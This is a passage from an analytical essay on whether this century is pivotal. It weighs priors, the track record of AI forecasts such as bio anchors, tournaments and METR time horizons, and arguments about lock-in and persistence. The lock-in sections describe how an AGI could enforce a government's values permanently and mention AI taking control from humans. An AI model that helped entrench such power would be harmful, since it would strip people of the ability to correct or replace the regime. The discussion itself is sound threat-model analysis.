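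Greg Lewis, another participant in the online debate, objected to how MacAskill reached this estimate. Moving from a prior of one in 100 million to 0.1 percent requires a likelihood ratio of about 100,000, which MacAskill gets from informal considerations, all with caveats, such as our early position, our single planet and our fast growth. Moving from 0.1 percent to 10 percent requires a further ratio of only about 111. Lewis asked why the arguments about AI couldn't supply this second ratio if such informal considerations can supply the first. People who worry about AI already know that humanity is young and lives on one planet, so he thought it misleading to present them with a prior that ignores these facts.

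MacAskill thought the charge was not quite fair, and he is right that a prior can leave out any information, as long as we add it back later. But Lewis's point means that a sceptic cannot dismiss the evidence about AI by saying that it has to overcome odds of a million to one, unless she also thinks that our early position and fast growth are almost no evidence that this century is pivotal.

### "The most" and "among the most"

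In the interview *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), MacAskill distinguished the claim that some short period settles most of how the future will go from the claim that this period is now. Counting centuries tests only the second claim, and the result depends heavily on how few centuries the claim allows to be pivotal. The table varies the claim while still assuming a million equally weighted centuries.

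| Claim about this century | Prior | Likelihood ratio needed for 10% |
|---|---|---|
| The single most influential | 1 in 1,000,000 | 111,000 |
| Among the 10 most influential | 1 in 100,000 | 11,000 |
| Among the 1,000 most influential | 1 in 1,000 | 111 |
| In the top 1 percent | 1 in 100 | 11 |
| In the top 10 percent | 1 in 10 | 1 |

The first claim, that this century ranks first, has a prior of one in a million. The prior for a century being in the top 1 percent is one in 100, which is 10,000 times higher, and such a century might well deserve to be called pivotal.

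Even this table depends on knowing how many centuries are pivotal. MacAskill prefers the claim that this century is the most influential, because exactly one century must be. But there might be no pivotal centuries, or thousands, and we can't find out which by counting. A reader has to use history or theory instead. If she thinks that 2 of the past 100 centuries shaped the long-run future far more than the rest, she might start at 2 percent, and a likelihood ratio of about 5 would raise that to 10 percent.

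MacAskill anticipated the reply that our time might be enormously influential without being the most influential. He said that being in the top ten is still very improbable, which is true, though being in the top 1 percent is less improbable. He also said that if superintelligence would settle the whole future, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest, its arrival must be the most influential moment ever, so anyone who can't believe that must reject their story. This is a fair challenge to the strongest version of Karnofsky's claim, but not to the weaker claim that this century will matter far more than most.

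His remaining reply is that donors should save their money if a more influential time is coming. But they can't count on passing money to people a million years away, so he also considers a narrower claim about the next 1,000 years. He calls this unlikely too, because it would require people alive today to be more influential than everyone else in that period. The counting argument gives a much higher prior for whole centuries, 10 percent, because ours is one of ten.

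### MacAskill's later work

In early 2020, MacAskill was becoming more sceptical of the hinge of history claim. He had lowered his estimate of extinction risk over the next hundred years, and AI stood out to him somewhat less as a pivotal technology. The published chapter still calls the claim "quite unlikely to be true".

By 2025 he was working on the possibility that AI would soon transform the world. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, written at the research organisation Forethought, he and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI able to speed up research could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a few years. They expected that people would then have to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, including decisions about new weapons, AI-enabled dictatorships and the ownership of resources in space. They also argued that people cannot leave all of these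 decisions to more capable AI systems later, because some will come too early or depend on what people do beforehand.

Their case is compatible with a low prior that this century is the most influential of a million. Someone can hold that prior and still think that a few decades of unusual danger are likely enough to prepare for. Their case is harder to reconcile with his earlier expectation that later generations, knowing more, would be better placed to act. If the important decisions come within a few years of one another, people who wait to learn more may find that others have already made them.

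## How well have predictions about AI held up?

If the prior for a pivotal century is low, the evidence needed to raise it consists mostly of forecasts about AI, a field known for failed forecasts. Early forecasters expected AI to advance faster than it did, but since about 2020 many careful forecasters have underestimated the pace of progress.

### From chess to Go

In 1955 John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed that ten researchers spend two months at Dartmouth College studying machine intelligence. They expected the right people to make a significant advance on at least one part of the problem in a summer. In 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

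Simon helped found the field, but most of his colleagues did not share his optimism. Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many computer scientists in the early 1970s as there were people who had made well-known public predictions by 1980, and most of those he surveyed did not expect human-level AI by 2014. Cowen warned that people remember the prophets who guessed right, but with early AI they remember the ones who guessed most embarrassingly wrong, which distorts the record just as much.

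Sceptics have a mixed record too. David Levy, a Scottish chess champion, bet several AI researchers in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years. He won the bet, but a computer beat him in 1989. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go, and it took nineteen. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI with alchemy in 1965 and lost a chess game to a computer program two years later, but he was largely right that the methods of the day would stall.

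*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five cases in detail, including Dreyfus and the Dartmouth proposal. Five famous cases can show how predictions go wrong, but finding out how often they do requires a large collection of predictions.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) draws on 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Ninety-five of them were about when AI with roughly human abilities would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if someone named a year with a 50 percent chance, he took that year.

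The two researchers expected the predictions to be poor. Experts judge best when they repeat the same task and soon find out whether they were right, but someone who predicts human-level AI may wait decades to find out. The predicted dates often differed by fifty years or more, though many were a similar number of years ahead. Of the 62 predictions labelled expert, 21 were for AI arriving 16 to 25 years later, as were 13 of the 33 labelled non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern.

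The joke that AI researchers expect the technology to arrive just in time to save them from dying seems to be unfair. Armstrong and Sotala tested it on 55 predictions whose authors' life expectancy they could estimate, and only 12 fell within five years of the author's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts make similar predictions, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column recording whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" rather than a model or an argument. As a result, they counted Ray Kurzweil and several others as experts in some rows and non-experts in others. Both accepted the correction, and Armstrong compared the groups again using an edited version of the data.

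| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The data are very sparse, but the groups look different. People who had chosen to work on general AI were the most optimistic. They may have known more, or they may have chosen that work because they were optimistic, and we can't tell which from the table.

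The disagreement and the clustering remain after the correction, and they are good reasons to distrust a date based on intuition alone. They are much weaker evidence that AI is far away. A 2008 prediction that human-level AI was twenty years away has until 2028 to come true, and even after half a century of wrong predictions that AI was twenty years away, the next one could be right.

Armstrong and Sotala also separated progress that needs only money and hard work, which they called "grind", from progress that needs a new insight. Project managers can often predict the first kind, while mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis. Many forecasters had assumed that AI would arrive once computers were powerful enough, without showing that no new insight was needed. The most influential forecast of the following decade relied on a careful version of this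 assumption.

### How "biological anchors" worked

Ajeya Cotra wrote the biological anchors report for Open Philanthropy in 2020. It is more than 200 pages long, and Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* suggests that it influenced many more researchers than read it. Karnofsky relied on it for his own probabilities.

Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. GPT-3, the largest model at the time, had taken about 10²³ FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). She based her estimate on six comparisons with biology. One was the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning, and another was that of all the animal brains in evolutionary history. Others started from the computing power of a human brain and varied the length of the tasks the AI must learn to plan, from seconds to years. Together, the six comparisons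 gave a range of more than 20 orders of magnitude.

She then estimated how fast three things would grow: the computation that a dollar buys, the dollars that developers spend, and the efficiency of their algorithms. Multiplying the three growth factors gives the yearly growth in "effective compute". If developers need R times as much effective compute as they have now, and it grows by a factor of g each year, the wait in years is:

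t = log R / log g

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, recalled that the biological anchors report gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the report also gave a 10 percent chance that it would arrive by 2031.

### The 34 to 88 percent objection

Luu, whose strict grading gave futurists low marks, thought the report made the same mistakes in a more respectable form. He drew on the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who argued that the model's results were little more than a restatement of the assumption that computers would keep getting cheaper. The table shows how the model's estimate for 2100 depends on that assumption.

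| Improvement in computation per dollar after 2025 | Chance of transformative AI by 2100 |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| About 860-fold | 52% |
| About 8.6 million-fold (as the report assumed) | 78% |
| Unlimited | 88% |

Luu complained that the person who chose this crucial number was not an expert on semiconductors, and that simply guessing 80 percent would at least have been honest about the uncertainty.

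He also misread one step, thinking that a sixfold improvement moved the result from 34 to 52 percent. That would have made the model look absurd, but he corrected his post after readers pointed out that the true factor was about 860. Each tenfold gain in hardware adds roughly six percentage points, as expected of a model that spreads its uncertainty over 20 orders of magnitude. One of these readers, who disclosed that he was married to Cotra, added that the hardware estimate was not arbitrary, since physics limits how large the gains can be and ordinary technological progress makes very small ones unlikely.

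Luu was still right that a long report can depend on a few guesses. But someone who accepted his whole range, from 34 to 88 percent, would have little reason to dismiss transformative AI this century. Even 34 percent is higher than Davidson's 20 percent. The range leaves out doubt about whether the model is sound, which is a separate reason to lower the estimate.

### The number that was wrong

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, compares the inputs to Cotra's model with later measurements. Her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were quite good, but she expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, and the measured figure was 10.7-fold. Most of the gap came from algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to improve by about 30 percent a year but which improved by about 200 percent.

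If developers needed a trillion times more effective compute than they had in 2020, they would wait about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. Correcting only the figure for algorithms would cut the longer wait to about 13 years, which is most of the difference.

Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a study of six image-recognition programs, in which the computation needed to reach a fixed score had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68 percent a year. She used a lower rate because she thought progress on a simple test would overstate progress towards transformative AI. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold depending on the task, and that it is faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious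 improvements.

The critics were right that one poorly supported number could ruin the forecast, but they mostly worried about a different number. Nostalgebraist had mentioned the weak evidence on algorithms, but almost in passing. The mistake also made the forecast too slow, whereas Luu had accused people like Karnofsky of rounding everything up.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argued early on that the model should not greatly reduce anyone's uncertainty about the date. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, also called the model overconfident because it used single values for uncertain rates of improvement. This criticism has held up best, since giving algorithmic progress a wide range would have put more probability on early dates without anyone having to guess the right figure.

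When a reviewer put the newer measurements into Davidson's 2023 extension of the model, which allows for AI that speeds up its own development, the median date moved from 2043 to 2030. Astral Codex Ten presents this as a partial vindication, since 2030 is close to what many people in the field now expect. But both the corrected model and those expectations could be wrong. Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody has yet tested the model's main assumption, that enough effective compute will produce it.

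Eliezer Yudkowsky had rejected the method from the start. He saw no reason to think that the computation in evolution or in a brain indicates how much an AI needs, and he expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. He added that, if pressed, he would say the dates were too late. No such break with existing methods has come, but he seems to have been right that the dates were too late. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* maintains that his objection to the method stands. That could be right, because good estimates of spending don't justify the biological comparisons.

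In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed that the report had most of the weaknesses critics named, but said its method was useful for setting rough limits on when transformative AI might come. The report has done reasonably well as an argument that transformative AI this century is plausible, but using it to argue that nothing much would happen before the 2040s meant relying on its weakest number.

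### A tournament that people could score

Cotra's report gave a probability for something that may not happen for decades. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helped to found, tried to connect such long-run forecasts with questions that can be settled sooner. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and finally argued with the other group. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. They could not wait until 2100 to award prizes on the long-run questions, so on those they rewarded people for predicting how other participants would answer.

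Months of argument between the experts and the superforecasters barely narrowed their disagreement. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Each side could explain the other's reasons but remained unconvinced by them.

By 2025 enough of the short-run questions had come due for the institute to compare the superforecasters with the experts. The two groups were about equally accurate over all subjects, but both had badly underestimated AI. On four tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the results that occurred, and experts had given 24.6 percent. One of the four was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where an AI reached gold-medal standard by 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and experts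 8.6 percent.

The institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risk. Neither those who were more worried about AI nor those who were less worried can therefore point to their record as a reason to trust their view of 2100.

One reason may be that the short-run questions didn't test judgment about how dangerous AI will be. Someone can foresee that AI will win mathematics medals and still think that governments will control it easily, or be surprised by the medals and think it very dangerous. The questions were also few and related. A forecaster who didn't expect a general speed-up in AI would be wrong about all four tests at once.

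The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts. In June 2026 it reported that the median panellist saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. To count as AGI, an AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute thinks recent test results show that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

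### Forecasts that moved both ways

In the largest surveys of AI researchers, Grace and her colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer barely changed between 2016 and 2022, from about 2061 to 2060, then dropped to 2047 in 2023. When they asked about the full automation of every occupation, the 2023 median was 2116. The two questions differ slightly, but they are similar enough that the 69-year gap is worrying. Alexander (2023) adds in *Through a glass darkly* that the researchers' short-range predictions looked good at first but did worse in the 2022 survey, when respondents often misjudged milestones that AI had already passed.

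Forecasters on Metaculus revise their estimates continually, and Alexander found some predictive value in their forecasts, along with signs that they overreact to news. In 2020, their median date for the first general AI system was decades away. It had fallen to about 2031 by the end of 2024, and was October 2032 in July 2026. The median date moved later while AI was improving rapidly, so these forecasts do not simply follow the latest excitement.

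The AI Futures Project made far more detailed predictions. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development within about two years. Its authors described it as one plausible course of events, not a confident prediction of the year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the project compared the scenario's first months with what happened. It estimated very roughly that the measurable quantities had advanced at around two-thirds of the scenario's pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. If that pace continued, a development that the scenario placed two years ahead would take three.

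The authors graded their own predictions, as Kurzweil did, and have an interest in looking good. Unlike Kurzweil, they reported that they had predicted faster progress than occurred, and their predictions were concrete enough for anyone to regrade.

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* (2026) gives its authors' median dates for AGI from 2018 to 2026. In 2025 they moved their dates further into the future, then began moving them closer again. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again.

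A forecaster who never revised a forecast through these years would deserve less trust than one who did. But when a careful forecaster's median moves by a year and a half in one quarter, readers shouldn't put much weight on the exact year.

### What AI could do by late 2026

In January 2026, Cotra, who by then worked at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published forecasts for the year. One was for the time horizon of the best AI system. To measure a system's time horizon, METR gives it software tasks, records or estimates how long each takes a skilled person, and finds the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. The best system in January had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra expected the best system's horizon to be 24 hours by December and thought there was a 20 percent chance that it would exceed about 40 hours.

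Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she conceded that this was probably much too low. She reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, already had a measured horizon of about 12 hours. She now guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Once a system solves most of the hardest tasks, its score can't be used to measure how much further its ability extends. By May, METR was calling any measurement above 16 hours with its current tasks unreliable.

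The horizon also depends on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon is around 20 times longer on large software projects whose results are easy to check than on METR's tasks. The author had expected it to be about four times longer. He thinks the horizon is shorter on tasks picked at random from the daily work of AI companies than on METR's tasks. A claim that AI can do "twelve-hour tasks" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of task.

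In August, Cotra reviewed ten other forecasts in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), scoring them with help from two AI models. For each of five kinds of task, she had named an achievement she gave about an 80 percent chance of happening by the end of the year and a harder one she gave about a 20 percent chance.

| Kind of task | Easier achievement (80%) | Harder achievement (20%) |
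|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Finish a game like *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player after 50 hours of a new strategy game: not yet |
| Organising | Run a child's birthday party: unclear | Run a wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard: not yet |
| Making games | Write a passable two-hour visual novel: probably done | Write an excellent ten-hour text game: not yet |
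| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: disputed |

If she was well calibrated, about four of the easier achievements and one of the harder ones should happen by December. The August results are compatible with that, although she judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she had expected. The disputed case shows that a forecast's wording may not settle whether it has come true. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, but several people doubted that the agents could explain the work well enough to write the paper.

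The differences between tasks in the table are at least as informative as the total. AI did best on tasks where a computer can check the answer and worst at planning a wedding, which takes months of dealing with caterers and guests. Cotra notes that tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI, so milestones chosen because they are easy to score will tend to make AI look more capable than it is at ordinary work.

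### Slower effects outside the laboratory

A forecaster who correctly predicts what AI will be able to do may still misjudge how people will use it. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. AI became good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still employ radiologists and want more of them. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, and laws, insurers and habits affect who reads them.

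Figures for companies in general are similarly mixed. In August 2026 the consultancy McKinsey reported that 40 percent of firms with revenue above a billion dollars were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that organisations will adopt AI slowly, though a year is a short time for profits to change.

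Forecasters have also underestimated AI's social effects at times. Cotra predicted that leading AI companies would have combined revenue of about $17 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the figure was about $30.5 billion. She suspected that the official starting figure for 2024 was too low, which would make her error smaller, but customers still paid more for AI than she expected.

It is disputed whether AI yet speeds up research in the AI laboratories, as Karnofsky's feedback loop requires. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In an independent test that July, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had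 posed the questions rejected both results.

Workers' impressions are also a poor guide to how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but the tools had made them 19 percent slower. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown may be out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a reason to want measurements instead of impressions.

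Cotra gave a 10 percent chance that AI would take over all AI research by the end of 2026. AI systems still seemed worse than people at judging which research is worth doing, so she thought it much more likely to happen within three to five years. But she added that for the first time she could see no solid trend showing it would not happen soon.

### From three years to several decades

A short record can be good evidence about a long forecast if it tests the same assumptions. Cotra's model implied that effective compute would grow about 47-fold in three years, but the measured rate implies growth of about 1,200-fold. A difference that large is noticeable long before 2050. The 2022 tournament included questions on several of her inputs, such as hardware prices and spending on training. Forecasters who want others to trust a fifty-year model should welcome such questions.

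The same record is much weaker evidence about assumptions it does not test. Suppose that before the tournament a reader gave equal weight to the experts and the superforecasters on AI. Her estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 would have been about 1.7 percent, the average of the experts' 3 percent and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. She then learns how much better the experts did on the four AI tests. If she treats these related tests as a single observation, the likelihood ratio is about 2.5 in the experts' favour. She should therefore increase the experts' weight to about 72 percent, which raises her estimate to about 2.3 percent. Even this change is probably too large, since short-run accuracy and long-run views were unrelated in the tournament.

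Past errors don't justify simply correcting AI forecasts for hype. Someone who had learned from Simon and Kurzweil to add decades to every AI forecast would have done worse than Cotra in 2020, and even worse than the superforecasters did on the Olympiad. The errors changed direction, and they could change again if money for larger computers runs out or AI continues to struggle with work that is hard to check.

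Anthropic's bold short-range forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 will soon be tested. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting* puts the chance that it comes true at around 6 percent. If it fails, people will have good reason to trust Anthropic's dates less. But someone who shares Karnofsky's two-thirds estimate for this century, and had put 6 percentage points of it on the period before early 2027, would then lower her estimate only from 67 to about 65 percent.

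## Which parts of the claim are long-range predictions?

Nearly all the AI forecasts that anyone has scored were about what AI systems would be able to do a few years later. Karnofsky's broader claim combines three predictions: that AI will be able to do the work of science, that those abilities will upend the economy and the balance of power, and that the results will last for centuries or far longer. Some of this is much less distant than the rest, but people who say that nobody can predict the distant future usually mean to reject all of it.

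Karnofsky's three probabilities (two-thirds, at least a half and at least a half) divide the claim in roughly the same way. However, the first also covers some of the transformation, because he defines transformative AI by its effects.

### Years, decades and aeons

In 2021, Karnofsky expected even odds of transformative AI by 2060, so his prediction about AI's abilities was a long-range forecast. Someone who now accepts the Metaculus median of October 2032 for general AI is looking only six years ahead. Studies of 25-year forecasts have little bearing on that prediction, and the record of recent AI forecasts is much more relevant. Distrust of long-range forecasts counts more heavily against someone who is confident that AI will not be able to do scientific research before 2100, because that prediction looks 74 years ahead.

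General doubt about long-range prediction applies as usual to the prediction of transformation. That prediction depends partly on how quickly firms reorganise and how governments react, which are the kinds of things futurists have tried to foresee over several decades. The three writers Arb studied predicted such effects less accurately than they predicted what the technology would be able to do.

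Nobody has scored forecasts comparable to the prediction of persistence. The longest-range questions in Tetlock's study looked 25 years ahead. Christian Tarsney says in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) that he knows of no data set of forecasts that look more than a century ahead. A sceptic therefore can't cite a record of failure over a thousand years and has to extrapolate from the decline in accuracy over shorter periods. That is reasonable, but it doesn't give a specific figure for accuracy over a thousand years.

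### A claim without a date

The claim does not need an exact date, but it covers such a long period that it is hard to test. Suppose someone accepts Karnofsky's two-thirds probability of transformative AI this century and spreads it evenly over the years from 2027 to 2100. If twenty years pass without transformative AI, her estimate that it will arrive by 2100 should fall only from 67 to 59 percent.

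Forecasts that put most of their probability in the near future are easier to test. In 2025, Metaculus gave AGI, on one definition, a 77 percent chance of arriving by 2045 and a 90 percent chance by 2100. If AGI had not arrived by the end of 2045, anyone who held exactly those views would have to lower their probability of AGI by 2100 from 90 to about 57 percent. Believers who want the century-long claim taken seriously can make it more testable by saying how much of their probability falls in each decade.

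No such remedy exists for persistence. If someone sets up a regime in 2060 that is supposed to last a million years, people in 2160 will know only that it has lasted one century.

### How quickly effects fade

If an effect has the same chance r of being undone each year, its chance of persisting for t years is (1 − r)ᵗ.

| Yearly chance of being undone | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years |
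|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An effect with a 1 percent chance of ending each year will probably disappear within a lifetime and almost certainly within a thousand years, while one with a 0.01 percent chance will probably last longer than any state ever has. The dispute about persistence is over which rate applies, and intuition is not much help, because few people have a feel for the difference between 0.1 and 0.01 percent.

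Uncertainty about the rate at which effects disappear favours persistence more than one might expect. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the rate is 1 percent a year and a 10 percent chance that it is 0.01 percent. To find the chance that an effect lasts a thousand years, she should average the chances of survival under the two rates. This gives about 9 percent, almost all of it from the case she thinks unlikely. If she instead averaged the rates first, she would get a rate of about 0.9 percent and wrongly conclude that the chance of survival is 0.01 percent. To get below 1 percent correctly, she would have to be about 99 percent sure that the low rate is wrong. Someone who says only that she has no idea how stable future societies will be has no grounds for that much confidence.

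### The case for lock-in

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his series and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) make a fuller case in *AGI and lock-in*. They argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed specification of almost any set of values without loss, and to build institutions that would very probably pursue those values for at least millions of years.

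On their definition, a feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was unpredictable beforehand and the range of likely outcomes is much smaller afterwards. A locked-in society can therefore keep changing. For example, if the United States or China came to dominate the world after the invention of superintelligent AI, its government might change many times, yet which country had won might still matter a million years later.

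William MacAskill, who doubted in 2019 that we live at the most influential time, describes how such an institution might work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant government would write a constitution, train an AGI to understand and enforce it, and make every military and police system loyal to it. Officials would store copies of the original AGI in many places. As the working systems learned and changed, officials could load a copy to check whether those systems still followed the constitution as its writers meant it.

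Keeping several copies of the text that records the values could make the yearly chance of failure so small. Suppose there are five copies, each with a 1 percent chance of being destroyed in any year, and officials replace lost copies every January. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all five in the same year is one in ten billion, and the text has about a 99.99 percent chance of surviving a million years. However, a war could destroy all five at once, and whoever controls the copies could decide to delete them.

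MacAskill answers the second problem by arguing that the usual causes of political change might also come to an end. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. A ruler who became a digital mind need not die, and he imagines Stalin uploading himself and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Designers could choose what new minds want, so new generations might no longer reject their parents' values. Eventually there may be no important inventions left to upset old regimes. Foreign rivals could disappear under a world government, or become harmless if star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack.

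A regime also wouldn't have to secure its rule for a million years at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government secure for 10 years uses that time to make itself secure for 20 more, then 40, and so on. Seventeen such steps would take it past a million years. If each step had a 90 percent chance of success, the government would have about a 17 percent chance of completing them all. If it instead faced a constant yearly risk of losing power, even one as low as 0.001 percent, it would have almost no chance of lasting that long.

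MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future will be, mostly through something other than extinction or AI taking control from humans. If he is right, at most two later centuries could remove as much, so this one would clearly be pivotal.

The argument that lock-in is possible is stronger than the argument that it will happen, which assumes that engineers can give an AGI exactly the goals they intend and that some group will be both powerful enough and willing to use the AGI for lock-in. As evidence that some group would be willing, MacAskill points to rulers who have tried to make their values permanent, such as Pope Innocent III, whose crusade against the Cathars killed about 200,000 people. Such cases show that rulers often want lock-in, but they are poor evidence that rulers can achieve it for long.

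His most hopeful example is the American Constitution, whose liberal values have lasted for some 250 years "in modified but recognisable form". But an institution with a 0.4 percent chance of collapse each year has a 37 percent chance of lasting that long, so this record barely helps us distinguish a fairly fragile institution from an almost permanent one. Also, the more modification we allow, the easier it is to find persistence, and the less we can infer from it about what life will be like.

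People usually doubt long-range predictions because so many unforeseen events can intervene. Lock-in is meant to stop those events from mattering, so the sceptic needs a reason to think it would fail. There are some good reasons, such as the possibility that a rigid system may meet a problem its designers never imagined. Nobody has run an AGI-based institution for even a year, and until someone does, it seems reasonable to give a lot of weight to failures that nobody has thought of.

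### Tarsney's model

Tarsney examines persistence as a problem for longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions affect the very long-run future. A donor makes a lasting difference only if the good state she brings about lasts and the bad state would also have lasted without her. If she gets an unjust law abolished that someone else would have abolished a decade later, she has gained only a decade, however long the reform survives.

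Tarsney calls anything that cancels the difference an "exogenous nullifying event". Suppose the donor's money prevents human extinction. A later war that kills everyone would be a nullifying event. So would the evolution of another intelligent species, because civilisation would then have returned even without her. He assumes that such events occur at a constant average rate r, so the chance that the difference she made still exists after t years is e⁻ʳᵗ, which is nearly the same as the formula above when r is small.

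Tarsney then compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 additional years of healthy life. Research on preventing pandemics might raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. He deliberately makes this increase tiny. He assumes that if everyone alive worked on nothing else for a thousand years, they would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, and that $1 million buys two trillionths of that labour. The donation therefore raises the chance of survival by p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

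If humanity stays on Earth and each year is worth as much as a year is now, the expected value of the research is approximately

p × v / r

where v is the value of one year of civilisation. Six billion healthy life-years are worth 600,000 times as much as the 10,000 the health programmes provide, so p × v is 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. The research is then the better choice only if r is below about 1.2 in 100 million per year. Tarsney considers this very demanding, since the chance that another intelligent species evolves may exceed it by itself.

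In his other model, people start settling nearby stars in a thousand years and spread at a tenth of the speed of light. The table shows the value of the research in each model, with the health programmes counted as 1.

| Nullifying events per year | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles the stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
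| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.012 | 47 million |

Nullifying events are ten times rarer in the third row than in the second, which makes the research 10,000 times more valuable if humanity settles the stars. This is because the difference the research makes lasts ten times as long, and the number of settled stars grows with the cube of the time available. The research becomes more valuable than the health programmes when the rate of nullifying events falls below about 1.35 in 10,000 per year, which Tarsney finds plausible but far from obvious.

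These results are sensitive to Tarsney's cautious assumptions. If $1 million raised the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and civilisation on Earth became 100 times more valuable, the research would be the better choice even without space travel, as long as r was below 0.6 percent a year. When Tarsney allows for uncertainty about r and about space settlement, the case for longtermism becomes more robust, but much of it then depends on small probabilities of enormous outcomes, which many people don't want to base decisions on.

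The model gives less reason to doubt that this century is pivotal than it may seem to. Most of the difficulty for the donor comes from p, because one person's money makes so little difference. But a century can be pivotal even if no individual has much influence. If humanity did go extinct, the change in its survival would be total, so p would be 1. Tarsney thinks that a person who knew the objective chances of every outcome could almost certainly find some way to improve the far future, so he sees the obstacle as a lack of knowledge rather than a lack of power. That lack of knowledge limits our influence in MacAskill's sense, but it doesn't make the century less pivotal.

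### The washout argument

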